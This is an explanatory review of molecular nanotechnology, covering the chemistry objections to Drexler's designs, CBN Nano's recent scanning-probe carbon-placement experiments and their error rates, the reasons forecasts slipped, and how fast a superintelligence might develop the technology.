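One chemist has gone further than Jones and argued online that "grey goo" is unlikely because nothing very different from a cell could do a cell's job better. Like Smalley, the chemist starts from the claim that controlling reactions takes something much like an enzyme. A catalyst has to recognise one molecule among many, bind it, and release the product. It must also use the energy of a favourable reaction to drive an unfavourable one. The chemist thinks this requires a flexible organic molecule that changes shape, and that such a molecule works best in water and can't work at high temperatures.

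On this view, a self-copying machine with a vacuum inside couldn't make its own ingredients. Its parts would clump together without a liquid between them, and gas would leak in whenever it took in material. Making diamond at ordinary temperatures requires chemicals so reactive that they would destroy any enzyme nearby. A machine with a diamond shell also couldn't grow and divide, because it couldn't remove carbon atoms from the shell. If the machine needs water, enzymes and ribosomes anyway, mechanical arms would add very little.

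Defenders of Drexler replied that parts can't clump together if strong bonds fix them to a frame, that an arm that controls where each molecule goes doesn't have to recognise it among many others, and that a shell could consist of separate panels that open when the machine divides. They also doubted that pumping would take too much energy, and simple arithmetic supports them. Pushing a cubic micron of air out against atmospheric pressure takes about 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, tens of thousands of times less than a bacterium needs to build a copy of itself. Leaks could still be a serious problem.

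The chemist's case also has many steps, and critics noted that it could fail if just one or two were wrong. One joked that a similar list of difficulties would prove organic life impossible. This is a fair objection to treating a list of unsolved problems as a proof. But the steps are not independent, because most of them depend on the idea that life has already found the best ways to do chemistry in ordinary conditions. If that is true, many different proposals for nanobots would fail for the same reason.

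The evidence for that idea is strongest for basic reactions in water, which evolution has refined for billions of years, and weaker for machines that evolution could not reach in small steps. Even so, a free-living nanobot would face most of the chemist's difficulties at once, since it would have to find and purify food, power itself and compete with bacteria. A desktop nanofactory could use purified gases, mains electricity, large external pumps and replacement parts, and it would not have to compete with bacteria.

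## What have laboratories achieved?

In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported dragging 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface with a scanning tunneling microscope (STM) to spell the company's name. The experiment showed control of position but involved no real chemistry, because xenon hardly reacts with anything and only weak forces held the atoms to the metal. Others soon learned to knock single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface with electrons from the microscope's tip. Researchers later put phosphorus atoms into the gaps and made transistors that depend on a single atom.

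Placing phosphorus this way is still not mechanosynthesis, because electrons break the bonds and the phosphorus arrives in gas molecules that land at random angles. In 2003 a Japanese team pulled selected silicon atoms out of a surface by mechanical force alone. But they could not choose or reproduce the exact structure of the tip's end, so the tip was a poor starting point for a longer series of reactions.

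### The Nanofactory Collaboration

In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration began working towards a factory that builds diamond, without the protein stage that Drexler had proposed. Its members planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to build complicated structures under computer control, run many tools at once, and finally build the factory. Almost everyone involved was a theorist, and nearly all of the group's publications were calculations.

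The tool the designers studied most was a small, diamond-like cage of carbon atoms with germanium atoms at two of its corners. The germanium atoms held a pair of carbon atoms, which the tool was supposed to press onto bare diamond. Carbon bonds more weakly to germanium than to other carbon, so the designers hoped that when the tool was pulled back, the pair would stay on the diamond.

In a 2004 simulation, the carbon pair bonded readily to the diamond, lowering the energy by about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, which a mechanical arm could easily supply. But the energy was lower if the pair came away with the tool than if it stayed on the diamond. The germanium tool failed to deposit its pair in four of five runs, and a version with silicon corners failed every time. The team also found that tools could ruin each other if two fused at their carbon pairs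 or one tore hydrogen off another.

A more detailed simulation in 2006 gave the opposite result. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, it took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, and the germanium tool placed its pair of atoms successfully both at room temperature and at 80 kelvin. The paper, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, calculated the forces on the atoms from quantum mechanics at each step of the motion. A computational physicist who later reviewed the work found it odd that the tool would reliably end up in the higher-energy state. This is possible, because which bond breaks first under tension depends on how the strain is shared as well as on the final energy. But the two simulations of the reaction disagree so badly that it has to be tested by experiment.

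According to IEEE Spectrum, Moriarty complained at the 2005 Nottingham debate that nobody had done even the most basic step, pulling one hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. He then became the collaboration's only experimentalist. His project began in 2008 and used an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between its tip and a surface.

After ten months on diamond, Moriarty's group had only a few poorly resolved images. Experimenters working on silicon can restore a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface, which leaves silicon atoms at its end. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group repeatedly had to move a damaged tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon only needs to be heated to about 1,200 °C and cooled. The group moved to silicon and flipped pairs of surface atoms between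 two positions by force alone. This mechanical switch was a useful result, but making it did not involve adding any atoms.

The calculations had covered bond energies in great detail but not how to clean a probe tip. In 2023 the physicist who reviewed the work judged research on diamond mechanosynthesis to be "fairly dead", though he allowed that a new technique might revive it. Moriarty told him that nobody had yet built even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. This assessment was reasonable given what was public in 2023, but it predates the experiments that a Canadian company began to publish in 2025.

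### A microscope turned around

Some of the collaboration's members had meanwhile gone into business. *Free Astronomy Magazine* (2026), a page on Somewhereville, the personal website of the computational chemist Damian Allis, gives a short history of one firm. Allis joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies, based in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle co-authored its main papers, and the Canadian government has funded part of the research.

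The company's first experimental paper came out in August 2025. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes it as a study of molecules that attach to silicon and, once activated, present a single carbon atom with two hydrogens, which is nearly the smallest usable building block. The next step was to use such molecules.

An ordinary scanning tunneling microscope (STM) has a sharp metal tip, and the arrangement of the tip's last few atoms is usually uncertain. The microscope can still take pictures, but a chemist can't plan a reaction that uses the tip as a reagent without knowing its structure. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, avoided this problem by swapping the roles of tip and sample.

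The moving part of the microscope is a silicon pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes blunts the point and leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across, which serves as the workpiece. The tools are molecules standing on a flat silicon surface opposite, each with three flexible legs, a rigid cage and a head. The cage is adamantane, the smallest diamondoid molecule, with a germanium atom in place of one of its carbons. The head is a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine.

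When the pyramid passes over an upright molecule, current flows through the molecule because it sticks out furthest. The molecule therefore acts as the microscope's tip and produces a picture of the pyramid's end. Every upright molecule gives its own picture of that end. Some molecules land head down, but they give fainter pictures, so the experimenters can avoid them.

To remove a hydrogen atom from the terrace, the team takes a picture and picks a target. They raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off, which leaves the carbon pair with an unused bond. This exposed pair is the ethynyl tip that supporters of mechanosynthesis had long proposed for removing hydrogen. The team lines it up with the target and sets the voltage to zero, so that a current can't remove the atom. Then they bring the two surfaces 0.2 nanometres closer, draw back and take another picture. If nothing has changed,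 they try again 0.05 nanometres deeper. In their example, the hydrogen came off at 0.35 nanometres.

The team calculates that an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts holds the hydrogen in place when the surfaces are further apart. As the gap closes, the barrier shrinks and then disappears. The hydrogen is about 2 electronvolts lower in energy on the carbon than on the silicon, so it moves across even at 4 kelvin, where it has almost no thermal energy. The team then inspects the result using a second molecule that still has its iodine cap.

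Researchers removed the chosen hydrogen from silicon in 27 of 28 trials. Moriarty had asked for nearly the same experiment twenty years earlier, but on diamond. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 percent.

### Building with carbon

A factory also has to add atoms. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported doing this with the same tool molecule in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They started with hydrogen-covered silicon and used an electrical pulse to remove two hydrogen atoms that faced each other across a trough in the surface, though they could also have used the mechanical method. To keep loose iodine from contaminating the site, they removed the iodine cap from a tool molecule elsewhere, then lined the tool up between the two open bonds.

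With the voltage at zero, the team brought the surfaces together until the tool's carbon pair bonded to one of the silicon atoms. As they pulled the surfaces apart, the bond between the carbon and the tool's germanium broke, which left the pair standing on the surface. According to their simulations, the pair then tipped over and bonded to the silicon atom on the other side of the trough.

The team also placed pairs side by side, and they used a further tool to attach a second pair to one already on the surface, which made a chain of four carbon atoms. Nobody had reported this four-carbon structure before. To build two such chains next to each other takes four transfers, and the team recorded how often each one worked:

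| Result of the step | Successes | Rate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| A second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| One pair extended to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| The other pair extended as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

If the failures are independent, the whole sequence works about 70 percent of the time. The team also made an X from nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. The pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

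These yields are surprisingly high given the bonds involved. When the tool draws back, the carbon pair can break away from either the germanium in the tool or the silicon in the workpiece. The team calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts for the first bond and 5.139 for the second, so the carbon should be bound very slightly more tightly to the tool than to the surface. Smalley's sticky fingers objection would suggest frequent failures, yet the carbon nearly always stayed on the surface. Such calculations cannot reliably resolve a difference this small, which is also a reason not to rely heavily on simulations of tools that nobody has made.

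Preparing the surface turned out to matter as much as the tool. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (June 2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues used the same tool on bare silicon, which has open bonds everywhere. The tool deposited its pair of carbon atoms in only 107 of 197 attempts, and the pair could settle in any of three arrangements. Often the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Because the results were so unpredictable, the team could rarely get beyond about five operations on a planned structure. Covering the surface with hydrogen and opening only the two bonds they wanted raised the yield from 54 to 93 percent.

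Blue and colleagues also redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms, which the original had done unintentionally. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which should hold the carbon pair more firmly, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvin, and never left its carbon behind. They used it at 77 kelvin to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms. These small changes to the molecule turned a roughly even split between two outcomes into a reaction with no observed failures. Drexler had expected tool design to give this kind of control over chemistry. However, 163 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 2 percent.

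All of this depends on reading the pictures correctly. An STM picture does not show which element each atom is, so the researchers identify a new structure by comparing its picture with simulated pictures of possible structures. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (July 2026) checked the most important identification in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*. They put acetylene (two carbon atoms and two hydrogens) on bare silicon and stripped off the hydrogens with electrons from an ordinary metal tip. This produced features matching the same three arrangements of carbon pairs. Further electron pulses turned one arrangement into another but never back into acetylene, as one would expect if all three were the same pair of atoms in different positions.

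Since the two methods can go wrong in different ways, their agreement makes the identification much more convincing. The results are not fully independent, because the same company ran both sets of experiments and used similar simulations to interpret them. CBN Nano treats its underlying data as intellectual property, though academics can ask to see it. The best check would be for another laboratory to make the molecules and repeat the transfers, and Biostasis lists independent replication among the open questions.

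### How far is this from a factory?

Allis had worked on the theory for more than 22 years when the May results appeared, and he called it "beyond gratifying" to report experiments at last (Future Timeline, 2026). The biography on his website credits the company with resolving the debate over feasibility. The company has resolved the narrowest version of that debate by showing that a tool can carry a fragment to a chosen site, bond it there and let go, without water, enzymes or extra fingers. Smalley's better objection, that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, remains open because only a few have been demonstrated so far.

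In 2008, Freitas and Merkle proposed nine tools for building diamond in *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, which provides a useful yardstick for progress. The three main tools remove hydrogen, add hydrogen and place carbon pairs, and the other six support them. CBN Nano has now demonstrated tools that closely resemble two of the main three, but on silicon. The longest carbon chain it has built has four atoms, and nobody has used the method to build even a tiny block of diamond. Conference abstracts described by Biostasis suggest that the company's next experiments involve carbon pairs that carry one or two hydrogens. A pair with a hydrogen at only one end is asymmetric, so the tool will have to control its orientation.

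The carbon work also takes place at 4 kelvin and in an extremely high vacuum. The reactions are energetically favorable and don't need the cold, and the silicon-removing tool already works at 77 kelvin. But at room temperature the microscope drifts more, stray molecules move around, and a tool with an exposed bond has many more chances to react with the wrong thing. Nobody has yet shown that these tools would survive long enough at room temperature to be useful.

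Each tool molecule delivers one carbon pair and is then used up, so the experimenters have to find another upright molecule and line it up for the next pair. A tool weighs about twenty times as much as the two atoms it delivers, so a factory that used tools this way would mostly make tools. Drexler's designs avoid this by reloading tools on a conveyor, but the CBN Nano papers do not demonstrate reloading.

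The microscope also makes only one transfer at a time. A cubic micron of diamond, about the volume of a bacterium, contains some 176 billion atoms. If the microscope could place a pair of carbon atoms every minute without stopping, building that much diamond would take nearly 170,000 years.

Errors are an equally serious problem. If each step works with probability *p*, the chance that *n* steps all work is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 93 percent per step, 100 steps all work about 0.07 percent of the time, or once in 1,400 attempts. The next table shows how quickly this chance rises as the error rate falls.

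| Errors per step | Chance of 100 flawless steps | Steps with an even chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100 | 0.07% | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | about 70 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | about 700 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | about 700,000 |
| 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> (Drexler's estimate) | almost certain | about 700 trillion |

An even chance of completing a million steps requires an error rate slightly below one in a million. To be reasonably confident that a reaction's error rate is below one in a million, an experimenter needs about three million trials without a failure, which would take almost six years at one a minute. A single microscope could not come close to testing Drexler's figure of one in 10<sup>15</sup>.

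### Inspection and repair

These figures assume that mistakes go uncorrected, but the CBN Nano researchers inspect the workpiece after every step and have begun to correct errors. In one of the June experiments, an operation knocked a silicon atom loose and left it on the surface. The team saw it, and the next tool picked it up.

Repair could greatly reduce errors without making individual reactions more reliable. Suppose 7 percent of steps fail, and each attempt at repair fixes 90 percent of the remaining faults. After one attempt, 0.7 percent of steps are still wrong. After five, 7 in 10 million are, which gives an even chance of completing a million steps with no faults left.

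Repairing faults during construction works only if the builder can see and fix every kind of fault. Of the 351 transfers in the table of carbon results, nine failed because the tool removed a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site. That fault looks repairable, because researchers showed in 2017 that they could mechanically put single hydrogen atoms back onto silicon. MacLean and colleagues suggest that electron pulses could one day fix a carbon pair that settles in the wrong arrangement. But another 11 transfers, about 3 percent, produced one-off features that Cowie and colleagues could not trace to any known cause, and a repair is hard to plan for a structure nobody can identify. If 3 percent of steps caused permanent damage, only about 5 percent of 100-step products would be perfect, even if the builder repaired every other fault.

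Crowding may also lower the yield. The step with the lowest yield extends a carbon pair right next to a finished chain, where the new material can bond to that chain by mistake. The numbers are too small to prove a trend, but a solid block would be much more crowded than two chains on an open surface.

Defective parts can be thrown away instead of repaired. If a part takes nine steps, about half of the copies will be good even at today's yields, and a machine could join the good ones into something larger. Discarding the rest is practical if thousands of tools are making parts at once, but not if a single microscope has to make every copy. Taking a detailed picture after each step to find and repair errors is also far too slow for a device that is supposed to place a million molecules a second.

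### The softer, parallel route

In gene-h's 2026 Hacker News thread *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon*, the commenter jeremybarton argues that the basic scientific question is settled and that the next question is how to get large numbers of manipulators. (One of the paper's co-authors is named Jeremy Barton.) The commenter suggests using the new method to build manipulators that copy themselves, or starting with cruder ones made from proteins or folded DNA. The second option is essentially Drexler's 1981 plan, and research on its ingredients has gone much further than research on hard machines.

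DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund of Caltech introduced in 2006, folds a long strand of DNA into a planned shape using a couple of hundred short ones. Each short strand sticks to two or more chosen places on the long strand and pulls them together. Nobody has to position the strands, and billions of copies can form at once in a drop of liquid. Researchers have made boxes, flasks and simple robots this way, and one DNA robot has attacked tumours in mice.

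MNT Weekly Delta (2026), an automated news digest about molecular nanotechnology, lists arrays of reconfigurable DNA robots reported in *Science Robotics* in November 2025. The next day's MNT Weekly Delta (2026) adds design rules from the University of Texas at Austin that make DNA origami fold faster and with fewer failures, and a computational method for designing DNA structures about a micron across. These advances improve manufacturing, where CBN Nano's method is weakest. But folded DNA can hold a part in place only to within about a nanometre, while CBN Nano's microscope moves in steps a twentieth of that size.

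Drexler argued in 1981 that people could design proteins to fold predictably, and protein engineers have since done so. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 2025 his group reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that cut a common type of chemical bond and whose crystal structures were very close to the intended ones. These enzymes control a reaction with great precision, which DNA seldom does, and bacteria can make them in quantity. But they work in water, on the sort of molecules that enzymes normally handle, and none builds diamond or silicon.

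In a third approach, chemists synthesise small machines directly. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester described one made of a ring threaded on a molecular rod. The ring moves along the rod, picks off amino acids one by one in a chosen order and joins them into a chain, a little like a ribosome. About 10<sup>18</sup> of these machines worked at the same time and made a few milligrams of product. The group later built an arm that picks up a molecular cargo at one end, swings round and releases it at the other when chemists change the acidity of the solution.

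According to the digest, Leigh published a motor made from interlocked rings in *Science* in July 2025, and in November 2025 Kathan's laboratory used a molecular motor to direct the threading of rings onto rods. The second result is especially interesting here because one machine's motion determines what another molecule becomes. Leigh's chain-building machine, like the microscope's tools, makes only one product before it is used up, because the ring leaves the rod bare as it passes. Chemists also fix the order of assembly when they make the rod, whereas a microscope operator can choose each new site after seeing the last result.

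| Method | Working at once | What it controls well | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBN Nano's microscope | One tool | Single bonds at chosen sites | Slow, cold, few reactions |
| DNA origami | Billions or more | Overall shape, to about a nanometre | Too soft to place small molecules |
| Designed proteins | Billions or more | A particular reaction | Mostly limited to watery chemistry |
| Leigh's chain-building machine | About 10<sup>18</sup> | The order of parts in a chain | One short chain per machine |

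Combining these approaches by having billions of DNA or protein arms hold CBN Nano's tools would be useful but chemically difficult. Once its iodine cap is off, CBN Nano's tool is so reactive that it would take hydrogen from the nearest water molecule, or from the arm holding it, long before it reached the workpiece. Moving the arms into a vacuum would protect the tool from water, but most soft machines rely on water to bring them fuel and shake their parts into place. Combining the two lines of research will require either less reactive tools that work in water or soft arms that can move without it.

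## Why has it taken longer than its supporters forecast?

Most of the dates supporters gave for molecular nanotechnology have passed without it being built. The table lists their main forecasts, along with one from a historian and one from a sceptic.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Drexler, to the US Senate | Major applications "would not be surprising" | 2007 |
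| 1993 | Drexler, in *Wired* | Computers with molecule-sized parts | about 2015 |
| 1995 | Drexler | Ballpark figure for nanotechnology | 2015 |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology | 2010 at the latest |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Full molecular nanotechnology | about 2025 |
| 2000s | Nanofactory Collaboration | Commercial nanofactories | 2030 |
| 2013 | James Burke, science historian | A nanofactory for everyone | 2042 |
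| 2014–15 | Drexler and Phoenix | Possible, with enough money and agreement | about 2025 |
| 2023 | The physicist who reviewed diamond mechanosynthesis | Nanofactories, at the 2023 rate of research | 2083 or later, if ever |

People often say that *Engines of Creation* (1986) predicted assemblers within 30 years, as Peter McCluskey does in *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*. But the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book when it was new, took Drexler's estimate to be "under fifty years", which would run until 2036.

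Drexler disliked giving dates. Regis (1995) reports in *It's a small, small world* that at a Senate hearing on 26 June 1992, Senator Al Gore asked him what to expect by 2010 if the field got the kind of support biotechnology had received. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery behaves, but not how fast researchers would get through a series of obstacles. He then gave his usual figure of fifteen years. In 1994, according to the Foresight Institute, he gave two "conservative" estimates, 20 years for people counting on the benefits and 10 for people worried that a competitor would get there first. These are safety margins for planning, so they are weak evidence of when he really expected the technology.

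His *Wired* forecast, archived by Elon University, was firmer. He expected "remarkable results around 2015", with a million supercomputers of the day fitting into a pocket. The phones of 2015 fell short of that by a factor of at least a thousand. Yudkowsky was even bolder, though he has since told readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person.

In 2018 a Foresight Institute writer wondered whether molecular nanotechnology always seems about 20 years away. Drexler's forecasts from 1993 to 1995 don't fit that pattern, because they all point to roughly 2015. His estimate changed later, when he and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement about the route. Nobody met those conditions, so that forecast was never properly tested. But anyone predicting when a technology will arrive also has to judge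 whether people will pay for it.

In *The slow road to digital matter*, Jones distinguishes political, practical and conceptual explanations for the delay.

### Did politics starve the field?

Many supporters blame the scientific establishment for the delay. The Foresight Institute traces the problem to April 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that people might abuse the technology. Smalley was then the leading scientific spokesman for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, and the institute says he saw such fears as a threat to the initiative's funding.

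The best evidence for this explanation comes from a law Congress passed in 2003. An earlier version called for a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. The final version required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, which chemists had already shown. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine that wanted the original study restored, the change followed lobbying by the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in ordinary nanotechnology. The group's president ridiculed the idea of a plot as a fantasy of bloggers, but one of its officials admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study.

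The lobbying denied Drexler's proposal a fair hearing, but it probably did not prevent much research. A study would not have funded experiments, and the National Research Council's short 2006 review did recommend funding some.

Money was scarce. The Foresight Institute took in $814,135 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, another nonprofit in the field, took in $2,194. Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That is $15 million a year, or about 1 percent of the federal nanotechnology budget.

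However, Drexler had not tried very hard to get government money. At a Foresight conference in November 1998, he joked that he had never been turned down for a federal grant because "I haven't applied for any". MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) also reports that his circle's ties to cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, put off some mainstream scientists. Still, more than 120 of the roughly 300 people registered for the 1998 conference came from universities or government laboratories.

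Jones rejects the political explanation. He argues that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent career move for a scientist, and that an American quarrel could not have stopped other countries from pursuing the technology. If it were easy, he asks, why hasn't China built it? His argument works well against the claim that the establishment suppressed an easy invention, but less well against the claim that the technology needed a large, coordinated programme, because no country started one. British institutions were not enthusiastic either. The Royal Society reported that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Still, Moriarty won funding for his experiments in Britain, and his work on diamond stopped because of difficulties with the material itself.

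McCluskey attributes the delay to a shortage of money, without assuming a plot. He thinks Drexler assumed that some government could still run something like the Manhattan Project, an ability McCluskey believes the United States had only from about 1940 to 1969. Private investors would not provide the money instead, because they might wait 10 to 20 years for a return and then lose it to imitators. The first assemblers would help to build better ones, and the best might belong to another company. One reader replied that the real obstacle was the lack of profitable intermediate products like those that have sustained AI research. Both points seem right, but they imply that money is short partly because the work is difficult. Investors face a long wait because so much basic research remains.

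Even a sympathetic funder like Open Philanthropy had reasons to hesitate. Nick Beckstead, who wrote its assessment, had worked with Drexler at Oxford, and most of the five experts he interviewed thought some form of the technology was plausible in principle. But he was unsure whether faster progress would be desirable, given the danger of new weapons.

CBN Nano's recent success in placing carbon atoms on silicon shows that the establishment could not block a determined private company, or even keep it from getting government money. It also suggests that more money would have helped earlier. The paper reporting the result, by Cowie and colleagues, has 47 authors, all from the company, whereas the Nanofactory Collaboration had only one experimental group.

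### Was the work harder than it looked on paper?

Even with funding, the work was slow. CBN Nano's first experimental paper appeared eight years after the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the business. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to run many tools at once by 2023 but never placed a single carbon atom on diamond.

Jones thinks theorists underestimated the practical difficulties. In the discussion of McCluskey's essay, a scientist with a doctorate in scanning tunnelling microscopy describes some of them. An experimenter can create a vacuum so good that a gas molecule hits any given spot less than once a week. But on a very reactive surface, almost every molecule that hits sticks, so about 1 percent of the surface is dirty after 100 minutes, which is 1 percent of a week.

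Contamination would be less of a problem for a fast factory than for a slow experiment. If a reactive site were exposed for only a millionth of a second before its next atom arrived, the chance of contamination would be about two in a trillion, which is still more than a thousand times Drexler's target error rate. Tools and other exposed parts would have to stay clean for much longer.

The same scientist warned that a ratchet for dispensing single atoms would sometimes run backwards. A defender of Drexler proposed driving each step with 20 times the typical thermal energy, *kT*. The chance of a reversal would then be roughly

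e<sup>−20</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup>

At a million steps a second, the ratchet would slip about once every eight minutes. Reducing that to one slip in 10<sup>15</sup> steps would take about 35 *kT* of energy per step. With one such step for every atom, making a kilogram of diamond would take an extra 7 megajoules. A factory could supply that much energy, which is about a fifth of the minimum needed to extract the diamond's carbon from carbon dioxide.

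Other objections are harder to answer with a formula. Small clumps of atoms can settle into several different shapes, even when cold. A tool may pick up a cluster of the wrong size, or stick to something important. A stray molecule on the machinery might shift a carbon atom by a hundredth of a nanometre, enough that it occasionally fails to form the intended bond. The damaged part could then tear atoms out of the product, which could in turn tear atoms out of other parts.

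CBN Nano's experience best supports the practical explanation. Its researchers got results after they switched to silicon and used molecules as tips, which dealt with the problems experimenters had complained about. The theorists' work was still useful, since the company's tool resembles the ones they had designed.

Experts disagreed about where progress would come from. In Open Philanthropy's interviews, Drexler, Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone favoured soft materials such as DNA, while Moriarty was more enthusiastic about microscopes. Researchers using microscopes were the first to achieve controlled carbon bonding, but soft machines may still be the better route to a factory.

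### Were they the wrong kind of machine?

The defender compared the microscopist to an early blacksmith who complains that iron is lumpy and stone hammers crumble, and concludes that nobody will ever make gears. The microscopist replied that an inventor cannot tell whether the tools or the idea is bad. People can therefore spend years believing that a design needs only a few more repairs.

If the difficulties are practical, better tools will eventually overcome them, but if Jones's conceptual explanation is right, engineers should give up stiff machinery and copy living cells instead.

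Jones points to fields that did learn from cells. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on molecular machines, and Ned Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology, which can already produce some structures from a digital design. Cosma Shalizi (2026), a statistician who was won over by *Engines of Creation* around 1990, likewise notes in *Nanotechnology* that even researchers inspired by Drexler ended up working on wetter, messier and more chemical projects. Shalizi doesn't think this happened because scientists were too "hide-bound" to understand Drexler, and still considers the original idea worth pursuing.

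The comparison is suggestive but unfair. Soft machines would probably have advanced faster even if stiff ones were feasible, because soft molecules were already much easier to make and have customers in medicine.

CBN Nano's results count against the broadest version of the conceptual explanation, which would rule out dry chemistry guided by position. They leave open the version that matters most for a nanofactory, because a microscope of ordinary size moves the tools and the experiments include no molecular gears, bearings or motors. The microscopist thinks that Drexler's exact designs would fail and that repairing them without changing the philosophy behind them would be very hard, but that a superintelligent AI could probably make similar products in some other way.

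### Should Drexler's record count against his writing on AI?

In 1995, Drexler and six others from the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists, forecast when various technologies would arrive. Maxwell Tabarrok wrote a retrospective on these forecasts, which he introduced in *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023). *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an online essay, recommends Drexler's recent work on AI, but a commenter objected that his earlier predictions had gone very badly. According to the commenter, Drexler came last of the seven. He had expected that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

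The essay's author replied that readers should judge Drexler's arguments for themselves. The author added that if all these things happened in the next 30 years, Drexler would have been wrong by only a factor of two, which would be mostly a success. The commenter was very confident that no more than one of them would happen in that time. Another reader pointed out that *Engines of Creation* had correctly predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade.

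A list of hits and misses can mislead, because some forecasters take on harder questions than others. The 1995 exercise partly avoids this problem by comparing several people. But Drexler's four misses in it are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. He expected molecular machines to repair frozen bodies and scan brains, so being wrong about assemblers nearly guaranteed that he would be wrong about revival and uploading too.

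A factor of two was still a large error for anyone who had to make plans in 1995. It should lower trust in Drexler's dates, and in any step from "someone could build this" to "people will build this soon". The same caution applies to his work on AI, where a safe design might be possible but lose out to one that is easier or more profitable to make. The error gives much less reason to dismiss his arguments about which designs are possible. According to the essay, these are meant to widen readers' sense of the options, not to predict which ones developers will choose.

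### Do missed dates make the technology less likely?

The missed dates should reduce confidence that molecular nanotechnology is easy more than confidence that it is possible. Suppose someone in the 1990s thought there was a 40 percent chance that it was easy enough to exist by now, a 40 percent chance that it was possible but harder, and a 20 percent chance that it was impossible. The lack of nanofactories today rules out the first case. The second is still twice as likely as the third, so the chance that the technology is possible falls from 80 percent to 67 percent.

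History offers some support for treating whether a technology is feasible and when it will arrive as separate questions. *Futurism's Track Record* reports one person's impression, after looking up many old predictions, that futurists were far better at judging what would be feasible than when, and were often too optimistic about dates. This was not a systematic survey, and it may be biased because people may remember the futurists whose machines eventually worked.

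The record is even less informative about what would happen if research became much faster. The 2023 guess of at least 60 years was based on work continuing at its existing, very slow pace. If every part of the work went ten times faster, 60 years would become six. Jones accepts that AI could plausibly develop the technology quickly if politics were the only obstacle, but doubts that it would help if the design itself is wrong. That doubt is reasonable for Drexler's stiff machines, but an AI could choose a different design.

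## Could a superintelligence develop it quickly?

Many people who expect superintelligence think molecular nanotechnology would follow within a few years. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts the effects of AI, has written that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after getting started. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that AIs will soon be far better than human experts. But Cotra's forecast also assumes that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main obstacle to such inventions, and Epoch AI says almost nobody has tested this by estimating how hard any particular invention would be. The only public attempt it knows of is Damon Binder's study of solar power built by robots, which found that the system could double in size within weeks.

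How quickly a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology depends on which input is scarcest. Developers need insight to think of tools and reactions, computation to simulate them, and experiments to test them. A superintelligence would have plenty of insight, but if computation or experiments were scarce, more insight would help only where it could replace them.

### Thinking instead of testing

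Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that developing nanotechnology seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they don't expect the testing to take very long. They think a superintelligence could run at least 10,000 times faster than a human mind on existing computers. At that speed, it could do 27 years' worth of thinking while waiting a day for a test result, and could spend much of that time finding a quicker test.

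*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists several ways to do this. The answer may already be in old data. A superintelligence might also measure many things at once and untangle the results afterwards, or replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test is right 70 percent of the time, the majority verdict of 25 such tests is right about 98 percent of the time, provided that their errors are independent. Twenty-five simulations that share the same bad approximation may all be wrong together.

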